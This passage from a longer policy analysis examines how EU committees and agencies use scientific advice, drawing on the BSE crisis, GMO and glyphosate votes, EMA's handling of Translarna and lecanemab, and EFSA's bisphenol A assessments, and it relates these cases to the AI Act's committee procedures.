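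Committees leaned towards bargaining, and their Commission chairs mediated more, when decisions cost some countries much more than others. The chairs mediated less where cases were highly technical, which the researchers put down to the Commission's dependence on national officials' knowledge. Where ministers and parliaments took an interest, the Commission pushed its own line slightly less, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each step up in political interest. Commission departments differed by more than that, with agriculture and research scoring about half a point higher than tax and customs for pushing their own line. The department for the information society, a forerunner of the one that now houses the AI Office, had too few survey responses to analyse separately.

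These numbers record officials' impressions. Dutch officials rated the Commission more than 0.4 points lower as a mediator than Danish officials did, although the two groups sat on largely the same committees. Both countries are prosperous and northern, and officials from states with a different administrative tradition might describe the meetings differently. Few civil servants will admit to a researcher that they ignore good arguments, so the numbers may overstate deliberation. The finding that stakes matter is more credible than the estimate of overall deliberation, because it rests on comparisons between committees and not on how favourably officials describe themselves.

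*Most Common When Least Important* (2009), another survey, reached a similar conclusion about the Council's working groups, where national officials prepare decisions for ministers. The officials often discussed proposals on their merits, but less so when the stakes and political pressure rose. If comitology works similarly, officials consider scientific arguments most fairly on questions that few politicians care about.

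### What happened when the stakes were high: mad cow disease

In *The Perils of Committee Governance*, Krapohl and Zurek (2006) tested the two theories on BSE, or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle and can kill people who eat infected beef. It had killed 154 people by the time they wrote. They worked out what each government stood to gain or lose, then checked whether the EU's decisions followed those interests or the science. They did not interview the officials involved, who might have remembered the long-past meetings too favorably.

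British vets detected BSE in 1986. A working party set up by the British government judged that it would probably not spread from cattle to other species, although researchers had already shown that mice could catch it. The government treated this judgement as settled science for years. In Brussels, the Scientific Veterinary Committee passed the subject to a working group that British experts chaired and dominated, because they knew the disease best. A European Parliament inquiry later found that the committee's advice had tended to mirror the British agriculture ministry's view.

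The results were serious. In 1988, Britain banned feeding cattle and other ruminants meat-and-bone meal, which spread the infection. The EU did not follow until 1994, and until 1990 British producers could still export the meal they could no longer sell as ruminant feed at home. Between 1990 and 1994, while the epidemic peaked in Britain, the EU adopted almost no new measures.

Experts had a lot of influence in this period, in the sense that the Commission based its proposals on their opinions. But the experts who knew the most came from the country with the most to lose and were not independent of its ministry, a problem the agreement rate would not have revealed.

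On 20 March 1996 the British government announced a possible link between BSE and a fatal brain disease in humans. A week later the EU banned exports of all British cattle and beef. Krapohl and Zurek note that the ban protected consumers in the other countries and relieved their farmers of a competitor. Rules that would have cost those farmers money met much more resistance. A new Scientific Steering Committee, more independent than its predecessors, proposed keeping the riskiest tissues, such as brain and spinal cord, out of the food chain throughout the EU. The Commission's first proposal failed to win a qualified majority in the committee of member states, and the Council rejected it. A second version passed half a year later, but the EU postponed its start several times and it never took effect.

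In July 2000 the Steering Committee warned that nearly every member state probably had infected cattle of its own. Within months, wider testing found BSE in Germany and many more cases in France. The governments then accepted the ban on risky tissues that they had put off for years and temporarily banned meat-and-bone meal from all farm animal feed.

Krapohl and Zurek conclude that governments bargained throughout and solved the problem together only once most of them shared it. The 1996 ban on British beef fits either theory, because nearly all the known cases were British and the ban also made sense on health grounds. The years of delay over risky tissues are stronger evidence for their conclusion. The scientists recommended essentially the same measure before and after 2000, and governments changed their minds when tests found the disease in their own herds. A defender of Joerges and Neyer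 could reply that the test results were also new evidence, which reasonable people would heed. But governments had already received a scientific warning and had waited for proof that affected their own farmers.

The EU responded to the scandal by creating EFSA, a body outside the Commission, to take over the scientific committees' work. This addressed the dependence on one country's ministry but left the committees of member states in place. Krapohl and Zurek doubted that better science would restrain governments when a measure again cost some countries far more than others.

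### Genetically modified crops

The fight over genetically modified organisms (GMOs) tested that doubt with EFSA in place. A company applies for authorisation to sell a GM food or feed in the EU, and EFSA assesses the risk. If EFSA finds the product safe, the Commission drafts an authorisation and puts it to the committee. Some governments vote for it, others vote against it regardless of EFSA's findings, and several abstain. By 2017, no such draft had received a qualified majority for or against.

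Because GM food concerns health, the Commission cannot adopt the draft after this first deadlock. It then goes to the appeal committee instead of amending the text. Its *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013* explains that an authorisation leaves little to amend, so a second vote in the same committee would probably end the same way. The appeal committee usually deadlocks too, and the Commission grants the authorisation. Governments also deadlocked at both stages over the weedkiller glyphosate in 2023.

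Scholars disagree about who rules in such a system. On one reading, the scientists do, since EFSA's opinion is the only clear position left when the governments are deadlocked. *Why Science Cannot Tame Politics* (2013) points out that the Commission's decisions have invariably favoured authorisation even though the member states were divided. Weimer and Pisani's observation that decisions about risk are habitually defended in scientific terms suggests a different reading, in which political choices are presented as scientific ones. GM food law allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides safety. If it cites only EFSA's findings, it has made a political choice to decide on safety alone, without having to defend that choice as political.

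*Can Science Tame Politics* (Paskalev, 2012) describes the collapse of the EU's system for authorising GM crops. On 2 March 2010, after a process that had begun in 1996, the Commission authorised BASF's Amflora potato for cultivation. It was the only GM crop to win such an authorisation since the current rules began. The next day, the Commission's president announced a plan to let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU had authorised. Paskalev notes that the EU rarely hands a power back to its members. In 2015 Parliament and the Council changed the law to allow such bans, and more than half the member states used it to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory. On this account, scientific advice could lead to an authorisation but could not make governments accept it.

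Before 2011, the comitology rules required the Commission to adopt a draft if the ministers in the Council failed to decide, so it could say it had no choice. Regulation 182/2011 allowed the Commission to adopt such drafts but no longer required it to, yet it kept authorising GM foods much as before. It may have done so out of conviction, or because it would have had to defend a refusal against a lawsuit from the company.

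Deadlock adds to the experts' power. Governments may ignore EFSA without explanation, but when they fail to reach a majority, the decision falls to the Commission, which must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion. A government that dislikes an authorisation but abstains therefore helps EFSA's opinion prevail in practice.

EFSA's advice does not always prevail. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments then in the EU opposed the cultivation of a GM maize called 1507, which EFSA had judged favourably. Five supported it. Germany and three others abstained, so the opponents fell short of a qualified majority under the voting weights of the time. The Commission could have approved the crop but did not in the years that followed. It was apparently willing to overrule divided governments on imported animal feed, which few voters notice, but not on what farmers plant. That contrast is the best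 evidence that politics limits when EFSA's advice prevails. EFSA has real authority inside the Commission, where a negative opinion would almost certainly stop an application, but much less influence on governments that had already decided to vote no.

### What the AI Committee votes on

The AI Act uses the standard examination procedure. Article 98, which DATUREX's *Art. 98 AI Act Committee procedure* reproduces in the 2024 version, establishes a committee under Regulation 182/2011. Unlike some other EU laws, it does not forbid the Commission to adopt a draft without the committee's opinion. So if the AI Committee deadlocks, the Commission can normally adopt the draft at once unless 14 governments oppose it.

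Governments might still claim the exception for human health and safety, since the AI Act is meant to protect both. It is unclear which drafts would qualify, though one on medical AI would seem to qualify more easily than one on procedures for fines. Even if the claim succeeded, governments would only get a second vote, in the appeal committee. If that vote also ended in deadlock, the Commission could adopt the draft.

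Under the Act as adopted in 2024, implementing acts cover several matters that bear directly on expert advice, including the rules for the scientific panel, the conditions for evaluating general-purpose models, and how the Commission selects outside experts for those evaluations. Others deal with the procedure for fining model providers, supervised environments where companies can test AI, and technical specifications that the Commission may impose if the standardisation bodies do not deliver the standards needed. The 2024 text also let the Commission make a code of practice generally valid through an implementing act.

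The AI Committee has held few votes so far, the clearest example being the one on the scientific panel's rules. Regulation 182/2011 requires the Commission to keep a public register of agendas, drafts and voting results, so the public could see a run of deadlocks like the one over GMOs. The register does not have to show which governments abstained.

Krapohl and Zurek's argument is one basis for guessing how the Committee will behave. Most companies that build the largest general-purpose models are American or Chinese, so few EU governments have a domestic developer to protect. The main exception is France, home of Mistral, which joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in resisting binding rules for such models during negotiations over the Act. Because few governments face heavy costs at home, there may be more room for technical argument than there was over beef. That could change if a trade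 dispute with the United States made every government nervous about enforcement, or if more of them gained national AI firms to protect.

### What bypasses it

The AI Committee has no vote on delegated acts. The Commission can use these acts to change the 10^25 threshold, the criteria for placing other models in the systemic-risk class, and the list of high-risk uses. It must consult experts named by the member states, but it can adopt an act they oppose. The Council can then object only by qualified majority, and Parliament can object by a majority of its members.

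This makes passive governments even more useful to the Commission. Suppose the scientific panel advised raising the threshold and the Commission agreed. If 14 governments with half the population opposed the change, they could force an implementing act into the appeal committee. The same 14 could not block a delegated act in the Council, and the new threshold would apply unless Parliament objected. Scientific advice that has convinced the Commission therefore meets less resistance from governments when the Commission uses a delegated act. But Parliament has more power over delegated acts, because it can veto them, while it can only tell the Commission that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers.

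Robert argues that the division between the routes is itself political. The EU treaties reserve essential choices for legislation, and in 2012 the Court of Justice held that legislators may not delegate provisions requiring political choices that are theirs to make. Institutions that want to settle a question outside Parliament therefore have an interest in calling it technical. Parliament has complained that governments prefer implementing acts because these give national officials a vote. The compute threshold is hard to classify because measuring computation is a technical task, but choosing where the heaviest duties start is partly political.

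### Why the AI Board is a different body

A government could send the same official to the AI Board and the AI Committee, but the official would have different powers in each. A member state representative chairs the Board, while a Commission official chairs the Committee. The Board can advise on almost any question about how the Act is working, including guidelines and enforcement priorities, without waiting for a draft. The Committee can act only on a draft from the Commission. Population counts in the Committee's votes, so Germany has far more influence there than Malta, whereas a well-prepared official from a small country can have as much influence on the Board as anyone.

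The Board is thus more likely than the Committee to host the kind of deliberation that Joerges and Neyer described. Its members meet regularly, discuss problems before they have settled on positions, and have little reason to count votes because the Board's opinions do not bind the Commission. Their discussions may still determine much of what the Committee later approves, because officials who have agreed on a text on the Board are unlikely to contest it in the Committee. To test this, a researcher would have to compare drafts from before and after the Board's meetings, since a unanimous Committee vote could reflect either real agreement on the Board or a lack of interest.

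Through the Committee, governments help decide how the Commission evaluates models and chooses its outside experts, but neither body votes on what the AI Office then does about a particular model.

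## Why does the Commission usually follow the European Medicines Agency?

The Commission signs each medicine's authorisation and nearly always follows the opinion of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). National governments vote on individual products but almost never block one. Krapohl found that governments bargained over beef during the BSE crisis but deferred to scientists over medicines in roughly the same years. Both fields had scientific advisers and committees of member states, so the difference probably comes from the details of the procedure.

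### From application to decision

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug applies to EMA rather than the Commission, under the *centralised procedure*, which leads to one authorisation valid in every member state. Companies must use this route for biotechnological medicines and for new drugs against certain diseases, including cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's. The January 2019 version of Regulation 726/2004 sets out the steps and deadlines (EUR-Lex, 2019).

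After the company pays a fee and submits its file, EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) assesses the file. Most CHMP members work for national medicines agencies, though they serve in a personal capacity. One member becomes rapporteur and another co-rapporteur, and staff at their home agencies do much of the work. The analysis takes at least 80 days unless the two rapporteurs declare that they have finished sooner. The other members comment on the rapporteurs' assessment reports, and at around day 120 the committee usually sends the company a list of questions. The committee pauses the timetable until the company answers. It can also have an official laboratory test the drug, or send inspectors to the factory unannounced.

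The CHMP must give its opinion within 210 days, or 150 if it has agreed to an accelerated assessment. A favourable opinion comes with the draft product information, the label and any conditions on use, so the Commission receives something close to a finished decision. A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination, led by a different rapporteur.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
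|---|---|---|
| Opinion | CHMP | 210 days, not counting stops |
| Request for re-examination (optional) | Company | 15 days to give notice, 60 days to give grounds |
| Re-examination | CHMP | 60 days |
| Sending the final opinion | EMA | 15 days |
| Draft decision | Commission | 15 days |
| Written comments | Member states | 22 days |
| Final decision | Commission | 15 days |

The last four steps add up to 67 days, which EMA gives as the normal interval between an opinion and the Commission's decision.

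Governments normally comment in writing through the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use, a comitology committee, but any government can ask for a meeting if it gives detailed reasons. If a government raises an important new scientific question that the CHMP has not addressed, the Commission must suspend the procedure and send the file back to EMA. The company carries the burden of proof throughout, so the Commission must refuse the authorisation if the company has not sufficiently demonstrated the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy.

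The EU has just rewritten these rules. The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), with a transition period until 2028. The legislation will cut assessment time from 210 to 180 days and the number of EMA committees for human medicines from five to two.

### How an adviser came to dominate

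Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, asked why a body that formally only advises had in practice come to determine which medicines reached the market. Up to May 2001, the Commission had never proposed a decision that differed from the CHMP's opinion, and they knew of no later case. Of 262 decisions, the Standing Committee let 253 through in writing and discussed only nine at meetings. It supported four of those unanimously and five by qualified majority, and rejected none. Yet governments had strong formal powers for most of this period, because a draft went to the Council unless a qualified majority supported it.

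Gehring and Krapohl argue that the controls on the agency also bind everyone else, and restrict politicians and officials more than scientists. They describe three layers of control.

The first reason is the procedure. Because companies apply directly to EMA, the Commission cannot leave the agency out or pick other advisers, as it could with older scientific committees. National agencies have also worked on each opinion before it reaches their governments, so a minister who wanted to challenge the science would have to contradict the ministry's own specialists. The Commission has no scientific staff of its own to check the CHMP's work. Oversight therefore operates as what political scientists call a *fire alarm*. The overseers wait for someone to complain, most likely a rejected company or an outvoted member of the CHMP, rather than check every file for mistakes. The CHMP knows this and tries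 to write opinions that give nobody a good reason to complain.

The second reason is the law, which bases the decision on a drug's quality, safety and efficacy, with narrow exceptions for moral concerns such as abortion. Governments may not oppose a drug on the grounds that it would strain the health budget or compete with a domestic firm. This removes most of what they would normally bargain about. If they oppose a drug on such grounds anyway, the company can sue. Gehring and Krapohl thought it "hardly conceivable" that the Commission could reject a sound agency opinion without the courts eventually correcting the decision.

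The CHMP created the third layer itself. By June 2003 it had 146 scientific guidelines in force and 24 in draft, telling companies which studies it expected. The guidelines do not legally bind the committee, but it needs a convincing reason to depart from them. Gehring and Krapohl think it accepted this limit on its considerable informal power to protect its reputation for impartial science and to leave its members less room for bargaining.

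This explanation reconciles tight oversight with near-independence. Governments and the Commission can block any medicine, and that threat disciplines the CHMP. But the rules that restrain the committee also protect it, because governments and the Commission have few lawful grounds for using this power as long as the committee keeps to its scientific task.

The argument also implies that if officials could choose whether to consult a committee, they would be tempted to avoid it when they expected unwelcome advice. If the law set no precise criteria, they could reject an opinion for political reasons, and judges would have little to measure the rejection against. A committee that nobody could hold to account would also have less reason to argue carefully.

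Gehring and Krapohl also argue that a CHMP made up of independent scientists, which the European Parliament had pressed for, would have been weaker. An average application ran to some 250,000 pages, too many for one professor to read, so academic members would have had to rely on their institutes, some of which had industry funding. Otherwise, EMA would have needed a much larger scientific staff, which would probably have led the Commission and governments to supervise the agency more closely.

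### How strong is the evidence?

The figures don't show the reason for agreement. Governments may have let 253 decisions through because the CHMP persuaded them, or because their own agencies had already obtained what they wanted inside the CHMP. Gehring and Krapohl doubt the second explanation because the CHMP adopted only 23 of 242 opinions by majority vote between 1995 and 2002. If members had been pursuing national interests, they argue, majorities would have outvoted minorities more often. That does not quite follow, since people who bargain also reach consensus. Ministers in the Council are widely thought to bargain, yet they decide most matters without a contested vote.

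Their legal evidence was also weaker than it appeared, because they relied on the appetite-suppressant judgment, whose passages on scientific opinions played no part in the final ruling on appeal. A later case supports their argument better. In 2012 the Commission refused to authorise Orphacol, a treatment for rare liver disorders, although the CHMP had recommended it. The dispute was mainly about whether the application met a legal condition for relying on existing medical use. The company sued, and the General Court annulled the refusal within 14 months, in July 2013 (case T-301/12). The Commission authorised the medicine that September.

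Gehring and Krapohl's count ends in the early 2000s, and later evidence is less exact. The European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020), by the consultancy EY, covers 2010 to 2017. It describes the Standing Committee as a "last resort" in which governments seldom raise problems, and suggests that this is because they can ask their questions earlier, during the CHMP's deliberations. That fits both readings. On either one, the disagreements that matter take place in the CHMP, so studying only the final votes would miss them.

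### Translarna: a 14-month delay

Two recent cases put more strain on the system. The first concerned Translarna, a treatment for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2014 the Commission gave it a *conditional* authorisation, which allows a medicine for a serious disease onto the market before the evidence is complete. The authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company must do further studies to confirm the benefit.

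In 2023 the CHMP advised against another renewal because those studies had not confirmed that Translarna worked, and it repeated this advice in January 2024 after a re-examination. In May the Commission asked it to review the opinion using additional data from everyday medical practice. The CHMP also had to consider a new Court of Justice judgment (EMA, 2024). Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* called the request "a very rare move". It reported that the judgment concerned impartiality in drug approvals and that scientific questions from member-state experts had also prompted the request.

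The CHMP reviewed the new data, consulted more experts and reached the same conclusion in June 2024 and again in October, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*. The Commission followed the committee's advice and let the authorisation lapse on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna*. The manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics (2025), said the Commission had indicated that individual countries could still allow patients to use the drug.

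The alarm worked much as Gehring and Krapohl described. Questions from the member states set it off, the Commission sent the file back without substituting its own view of the science, and the CHMP's conclusion did not change. A count of how often the Commission follows the agency's opinions would record Translarna as a case of agreement. But the decision came 14 months after the January 2024 opinion, compared with a norm of 67 days, and the medicine stayed on the market in the meantime. The delay mattered a great deal to patients and to the company's revenue.

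### Lecanemab: approval despite a split

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, removes the protein amyloid from the brain and modestly slows early Alzheimer's disease. It can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and the risk is highest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. In July 2024, the CHMP advised against approving it. On 14 November, after a re-examination, the committee recommended the drug only for patients with one copy of the gene or none, as EMA explains.

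The normal 67 days for a decision on lecanemab would have ended on 20 January 2025. The Commission instead asked the CHMP whether new safety information changed its opinion, which BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called "an uncommon move". Alzheimer Europe (2025), an umbrella body for patient associations, described what followed in a letter protesting against the delay. The CHMP, which had adopted its November opinion by majority, reaffirmed it by consensus in February. But the governments failed to reach a qualified majority in the Standing Committee on 21 March, and the draft decision went to the appeal committee, which was due to meet on 7 April. The Commission authorised lecanemab for the narrower group on 15 April, 152 days after the CHMP's November opinion.

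The majority vote in November was the kind of alarm that Gehring and Krapohl expected, because outvoted members can report their doubts to their governments. The governments' split in March fits their account less well, since by then the CHMP had reached a consensus and dealt with the new safety data. Some governments may still have doubted that such a small benefit justified the danger. Others may have worried about paying for the drug and the repeated brain scans it requires, although cost is not a lawful reason to refuse authorisation. The votes were not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right.

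In both cases the CHMP's final position prevailed. Two disputes in two years are too few to show that deference is weakening, but the reform will make it easier to send opinions back to the agency. Under the 2019 text, a file goes back when a government raises a new scientific question. The compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated before the law's adoption also lets the Commission return an opinion on its own initiative "in duly justified cases". Officials under pressure from patients or companies could use that power to gain time without writing the scientific argument required to disagree openly.

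### Whose data, money and experts?

Critics of EMA have long argued that it is too close to the industry. The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis, whose work Gehring and Krapohl discuss, saw a bias towards companies in the design of the European system. Gehring and Krapohl answer that companies can hardly influence an opinion except through information and convincing arguments. But companies produce most of that information. They design and pay for the main trials, and the CHMP mostly judges what they submit. The compromise text of the reform would let the committee consider other evidence available to EMA, which should help where independent studies exist.

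Companies can also meet the test for bringing a court case far more easily than patients or doctors can. In 2003 the Court of First Instance refused to hear a case brought by a woman who had been responsible for testing a medicine and objected to its authorisation. Only a member state could easily have brought that case.

EMA also depends largely on the fees it charges. Its budget grew from €208.4 million in 2010 to €331.3 million in 2017, while fee income rose by 75%, according to the European Commission study. The fee gives EMA little reason to favour any particular drug, since companies pay it whatever the outcome, and for many products they have no other route to the EU market. A subtler worry is the advice EMA sells to companies on how to design their trials, requests for which rose from 332 to 471 over the same years. EMA may find it awkward to dismiss the results of a trial whose design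 it approved of. EY warned that such close cooperation could create a perception of bias, and cited an EU Ombudsman inquiry as a reason for clear formal rules. EMA's conflict-of-interest rules cover experts' private ties to companies but not the agency's own reliance on fees.

Member states also contribute expertise unevenly. Between 2013 and 2017, Austria, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom regularly held more than half of all CHMP rapporteurships, while Romania, Slovakia and Luxembourg held none. The United Kingdom has since left the EU. EY surveyed 288 experts from EMA's committees and working parties, and about a third doubted that all their fellow members had the right expertise. EY thought this did little harm because the less qualified members would be "silent observers".

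That observation weakens one of Gehring and Krapohl's main points. They saw the CHMP's consensus as a sign that many national agencies, with different regulatory traditions, had examined each drug and agreed. If a few agencies write most of the reports and some members stay silent, consensus may mean only that the other members trust the rapporteurs. EMA has tried to spread the work by letting rapporteurs lead teams from several countries. There were two such teams in 2015 and nine in 2017.

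### What medicines have and AI does not

The CHMP has settled standards for the evidence it reviews. In the usual trial, researchers give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, then compare results on measures they chose in advance. Guidelines describe what counts as a good trial for each disease. There is no equally settled method for evaluating general-purpose AI. Evaluators disagree about which tasks reveal a dangerous capability, and a model's score depends on the testers' tools and effort. Two competent teams can get different results, so a company or government that dislikes a finding can more easily find a respectable expert to dispute it.

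A medicine's file also covers one product for a stated illness, so the CHMP could settle its own dispute over lecanemab by excluding the patients at greatest risk. The law classifies later changes to a medicine by their possible effect on patients, and the most serious changes need a full new assessment. A general-purpose model has no comparable stated use and no fixed group of users, and its developer may update it several times in the 210 days that the CHMP takes to assess one drug. The people at risk may never use the model, so assessors cannot weigh benefit against harm for the same person, as they do with a patient.

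EMA probably benefits most from the requirement that drugs be approved before sale. A company cannot sell its drug until the Commission decides, and delay costs it money, so it answers the agency's questions promptly. Under the AI Act, by contrast, companies can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval, and the model can stay on the market while the AI Office investigates, so delay usually suits them.

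The scientific panel also resembles the committee that Gehring and Krapohl expected to be weak, because its members are mostly academics who have no national agencies to read large files for them.

The best parallel for AI is therefore Translarna, which was already on sale when the CHMP withdrew its support. The CHMP had clear legal criteria, the company bore the burden of proof, and the authorisation would expire unless the Commission renewed it. Even so, the CHMP's advice took 14 months to have an effect. Scientists who advised the AI Office to restrict a widely used model would have none of those three advantages.

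## When and why is the European Food Safety Authority's advice disputed?

EFSA gives the same kind of non-binding advice as EMA, but its opinions are publicly disputed much more often. Patients choose to take a medicine and hope to benefit from it, whereas nobody chooses to eat traces of weedkiller or of the coating inside a tin, and most of the benefit from these goes to farmers and manufacturers. EFSA also has more rivals, since several member states have agencies that assess the same substances, and some of these agencies have publicly contradicted it.

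### How EFSA produces an opinion

EFSA, which the EU founded in 2002 after the BSE crisis, does most of its work at the Commission's request. Parliament and national governments can also send it questions, and it can take up questions itself. Its staff in Parma, Italy, agree on the terms and the deadline, then collect the studies. A panel of outside scientists answers the question. The members keep their jobs at universities and public institutes, so a smaller working group usually prepares the draft with the staff. The full panel then discusses and adopts it, by majority if necessary, and EFSA publishes the result.

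*Expertise, politics and public opinion at the crossroads* (Bazzan and Migliorati, 2020) describes a different procedure for pesticides. The manufacturer applies to one member state, whose agency writes the first assessment. EFSA normally has 120 days to review it with experts from the national agencies. The Commission then has six months to put a draft approval or refusal to a comitology committee.

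EU food law requires EFSA and a national agency to work together if they reach substantially different scientific conclusions. They must either resolve the difference or write a joint document explaining the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. Neither agency has to change its conclusions. A similar duty applies between EFSA and other EU agencies, but not between EFSA and international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

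### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and in the coatings inside food tins, and small amounts pass into food. Because it can imitate the hormone oestrogen, researchers have tested it for effects on fertility and brain development, among other things. EFSA judged normal exposure safe in 2006 and 2010, but in September 2011 the French agency ANSES warned of health effects even at low doses. A month later the lower house of the French parliament voted almost unanimously to ban BPA from all food packaging, and the ban took full effect in 2015.

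Four other governments complained that France was creating a trade barrier. The Commission asked EFSA to examine the French reports, and the two agencies met, as the law required. In January 2015 EFSA again concluded that BPA posed no health risk at current exposure, even to unborn children. The agencies were no closer to agreement, but they met their duty to explain the divergence, stating jointly that they had selected their evidence differently. ANSES had picked its key studies with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions, whereas EFSA had weighed all the available studies by quality and relevance.

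Rimkutė's *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2018) argues that each agency it studied protected the part of its reputation that was under threat. Building on Carpenter's theory, the article predicts that an agency will present itself as a guardian of the public if its most powerful audiences all want the same thing. If its audiences disagree and none can dictate to it, the agency will stress its scientific rigour.

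Rimkutė read official documents and trade press, attended a public EFSA meeting on BPA and interviewed 13 people: six academics, three industry experts, three agency officials and one NGO representative. In France, campaigners, worried consumers, the health ministry and parliament pressed for protection. At EU level, French NGOs accused EFSA of being too close to industry, while manufacturers accused ANSES of claiming more than the data supported. Most governments stayed out of the dispute, and the Commission waited. EFSA spent almost three years on its new assessment and emphasised its methods. One academic recalled, "We knew what we were writing would be read very carefully."

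The pattern fits the theory, but comparing two agencies on one chemical cannot rule out other explanations, such as industry capture, and Rimkutė acknowledges not having tested any. Rimkutė also treats the assessments as closer in time than they were. ANSES gave its warning more than three years before EFSA finished, so EFSA had more studies to consider.

Roger Genet, the head of ANSES, replied in *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, ‘Organizational reputation and risk regulation’* (2019) that independent scientists, recruited through an open call, had done the French work with procedures similar to EFSA's and no prior leaning towards protection. Rimkutė had claimed that ANSES assessed only whether BPA could cause harm, not how likely the harm was. Genet answered that a 2013 report had estimated people's exposure, and that Rimkutė's article relied on a 2011 press pack. The article's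 reference list bears out the point about the press pack, so its evidence on how the French scientists reasoned is thin, though its evidence on the political pressure around them is better. Genet had an agency to defend, and his reply does not explain why two groups with similar procedures reached opposite conclusions.

EFSA changed its position in April 2023, when it cut the *tolerable daily intake* by a factor of 20,000. This is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Assessors calculate it by finding a dose close to where an effect appears in animals, converting it to a human equivalent and dividing by a safety factor. In 2015 EFSA's panel used a dose based on kidney changes in mice, equivalent to 609 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in humans, and divided it by 150 to get about 4 micrograms. In 2023 it used a dose based on an increase in one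 type of immune cell in mice, equivalent to 0.0082 micrograms, and divided it by 50 to get about 0.0002. Many Europeans consume far more than that, so EFSA declared a health concern.

The safety factor became smaller, so the whole reduction in EFSA's limit came from choosing a different effect. New studies had made that choice possible, but treating extra immune cells as harm was a judgement. EMA and the German risk assessment agency, BfR, rejected that judgement because nobody had shown that the change in cells leads to disease. BfR's limit was 1,000 times higher than EFSA's.

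In December 2024 the Commission banned BPA from most food packaging, after EFSA changed its position. For more than a decade, while EFSA was still offering reassurance, the Commission had declined to extend the French ban to the whole EU despite ANSES's warnings about BPA. The timing is good evidence that EFSA influenced the decision, and it suggests that the Commission gave EFSA an authority that it did not give ANSES, EMA or BfR.

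### Why EFSA and the cancer agency differed on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, while the EU was reassessing it, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

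EFSA's sentence, like IARC's assessment, was about *hazard*, whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. The agencies' general tasks differ, because IARC assesses hazard while EFSA assesses *risk*, how likely a substance is to cause cancer at the doses people encounter. This difference is a common explanation for the contradiction but does not resolve it, since both were addressing hazard in this case. The 2017 opinion of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) was also about hazard, and found that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. ECHA decides how to classify a substance by detailed hazard criteria, according to its *Explanatory note on an opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling*.

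The agencies had used different studies. IARC considers only publicly available research, so that anyone can check its reasoning. EFSA also considered the unpublished animal studies that manufacturers must pay for and submit. Critics saw this as industry influence. Regulators replied that such studies follow strict laboratory standards and come with more detailed data than most journal articles.

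They also gave different weight to tests of the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate. EFSA preferred studies of glyphosate alone, because the other ingredients might explain the genetic damage seen with some products, according to EUFIC's *Is glyphosate banned in the EU due to its harmful effect*. Under EU law, EFSA assesses the active substance, and national authorities authorise the finished products. A product could therefore be harmful without contradicting EFSA's conclusion about glyphosate.

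Experts disagreed even when they looked at the same tumours. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022), the toxicologist Peter Clausing accused ECHA of dismissing tumour findings in five mouse and seven rat studies. ECHA (2022) told another group of critics that its committee had considered all the information in an extensive report and all the comments on it.

The dispute is partly statistical. Researchers compare many types of tumour in treated and untreated animals, and a conventional test flags a difference by chance about one time in 20. Ten studies with 20 tumour types each would involve 200 comparisons, so a harmless substance could produce about ten false positives. EU assessors discounted increases that did not recur in similar studies or that appeared only at very high doses. Their critics put more weight on trend tests, which check whether tumours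 become more common as the dose rises and can detect effects too weak to stand out in any one group. Both approaches are respectable, and the choice between them depends partly on whether one worries more about a false alarm or a missed carcinogen.

The argument over glyphosate continued in 2025, when the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, reported more tumours in rats given glyphosate at doses that regulators consider safe. The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to obtain the raw data and reconsider their conclusions, according to its *Status of glyphosate in the EU*. It promised to amend or withdraw the approval immediately if either agency found that glyphosate no longer met the criteria, according to Environmental Health News' *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*. On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee again found no grounds to classify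 glyphosate as a carcinogen, according to Food Safety Magazine.

### The votes of 2016, 2017 and 2023

The renewal had looked routine before IARC's report. In March 2016 the Commission planned a new 15-year approval, in line with EFSA's conclusion, but postponed the vote when France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden objected. In June, 20 governments supported a shorter approval, one opposed it and seven abstained. The abstainers included Germany, France and Italy, so the supporters represented too little of the EU's population for the proposal to pass. The appeal committee also deadlocked, and the Commission extended the old approval for up to 18 months while ECHA examined the cancer question.

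ECHA's favourable opinion did not settle the dispute. More than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition to the Commission, calling for a ban on glyphosate. Parliament asked the Commission to phase it out by 15 December 2022. On 9 November 2017 the governments voted on a five-year renewal, with 14 in favour, nine against and five abstaining. The appeal committee approved the renewal on 27 November, after Germany's agriculture minister voted in favour, contrary to the government's agreed position. The new approval was due to expire on the same date Parliament had requested for the phase-out.

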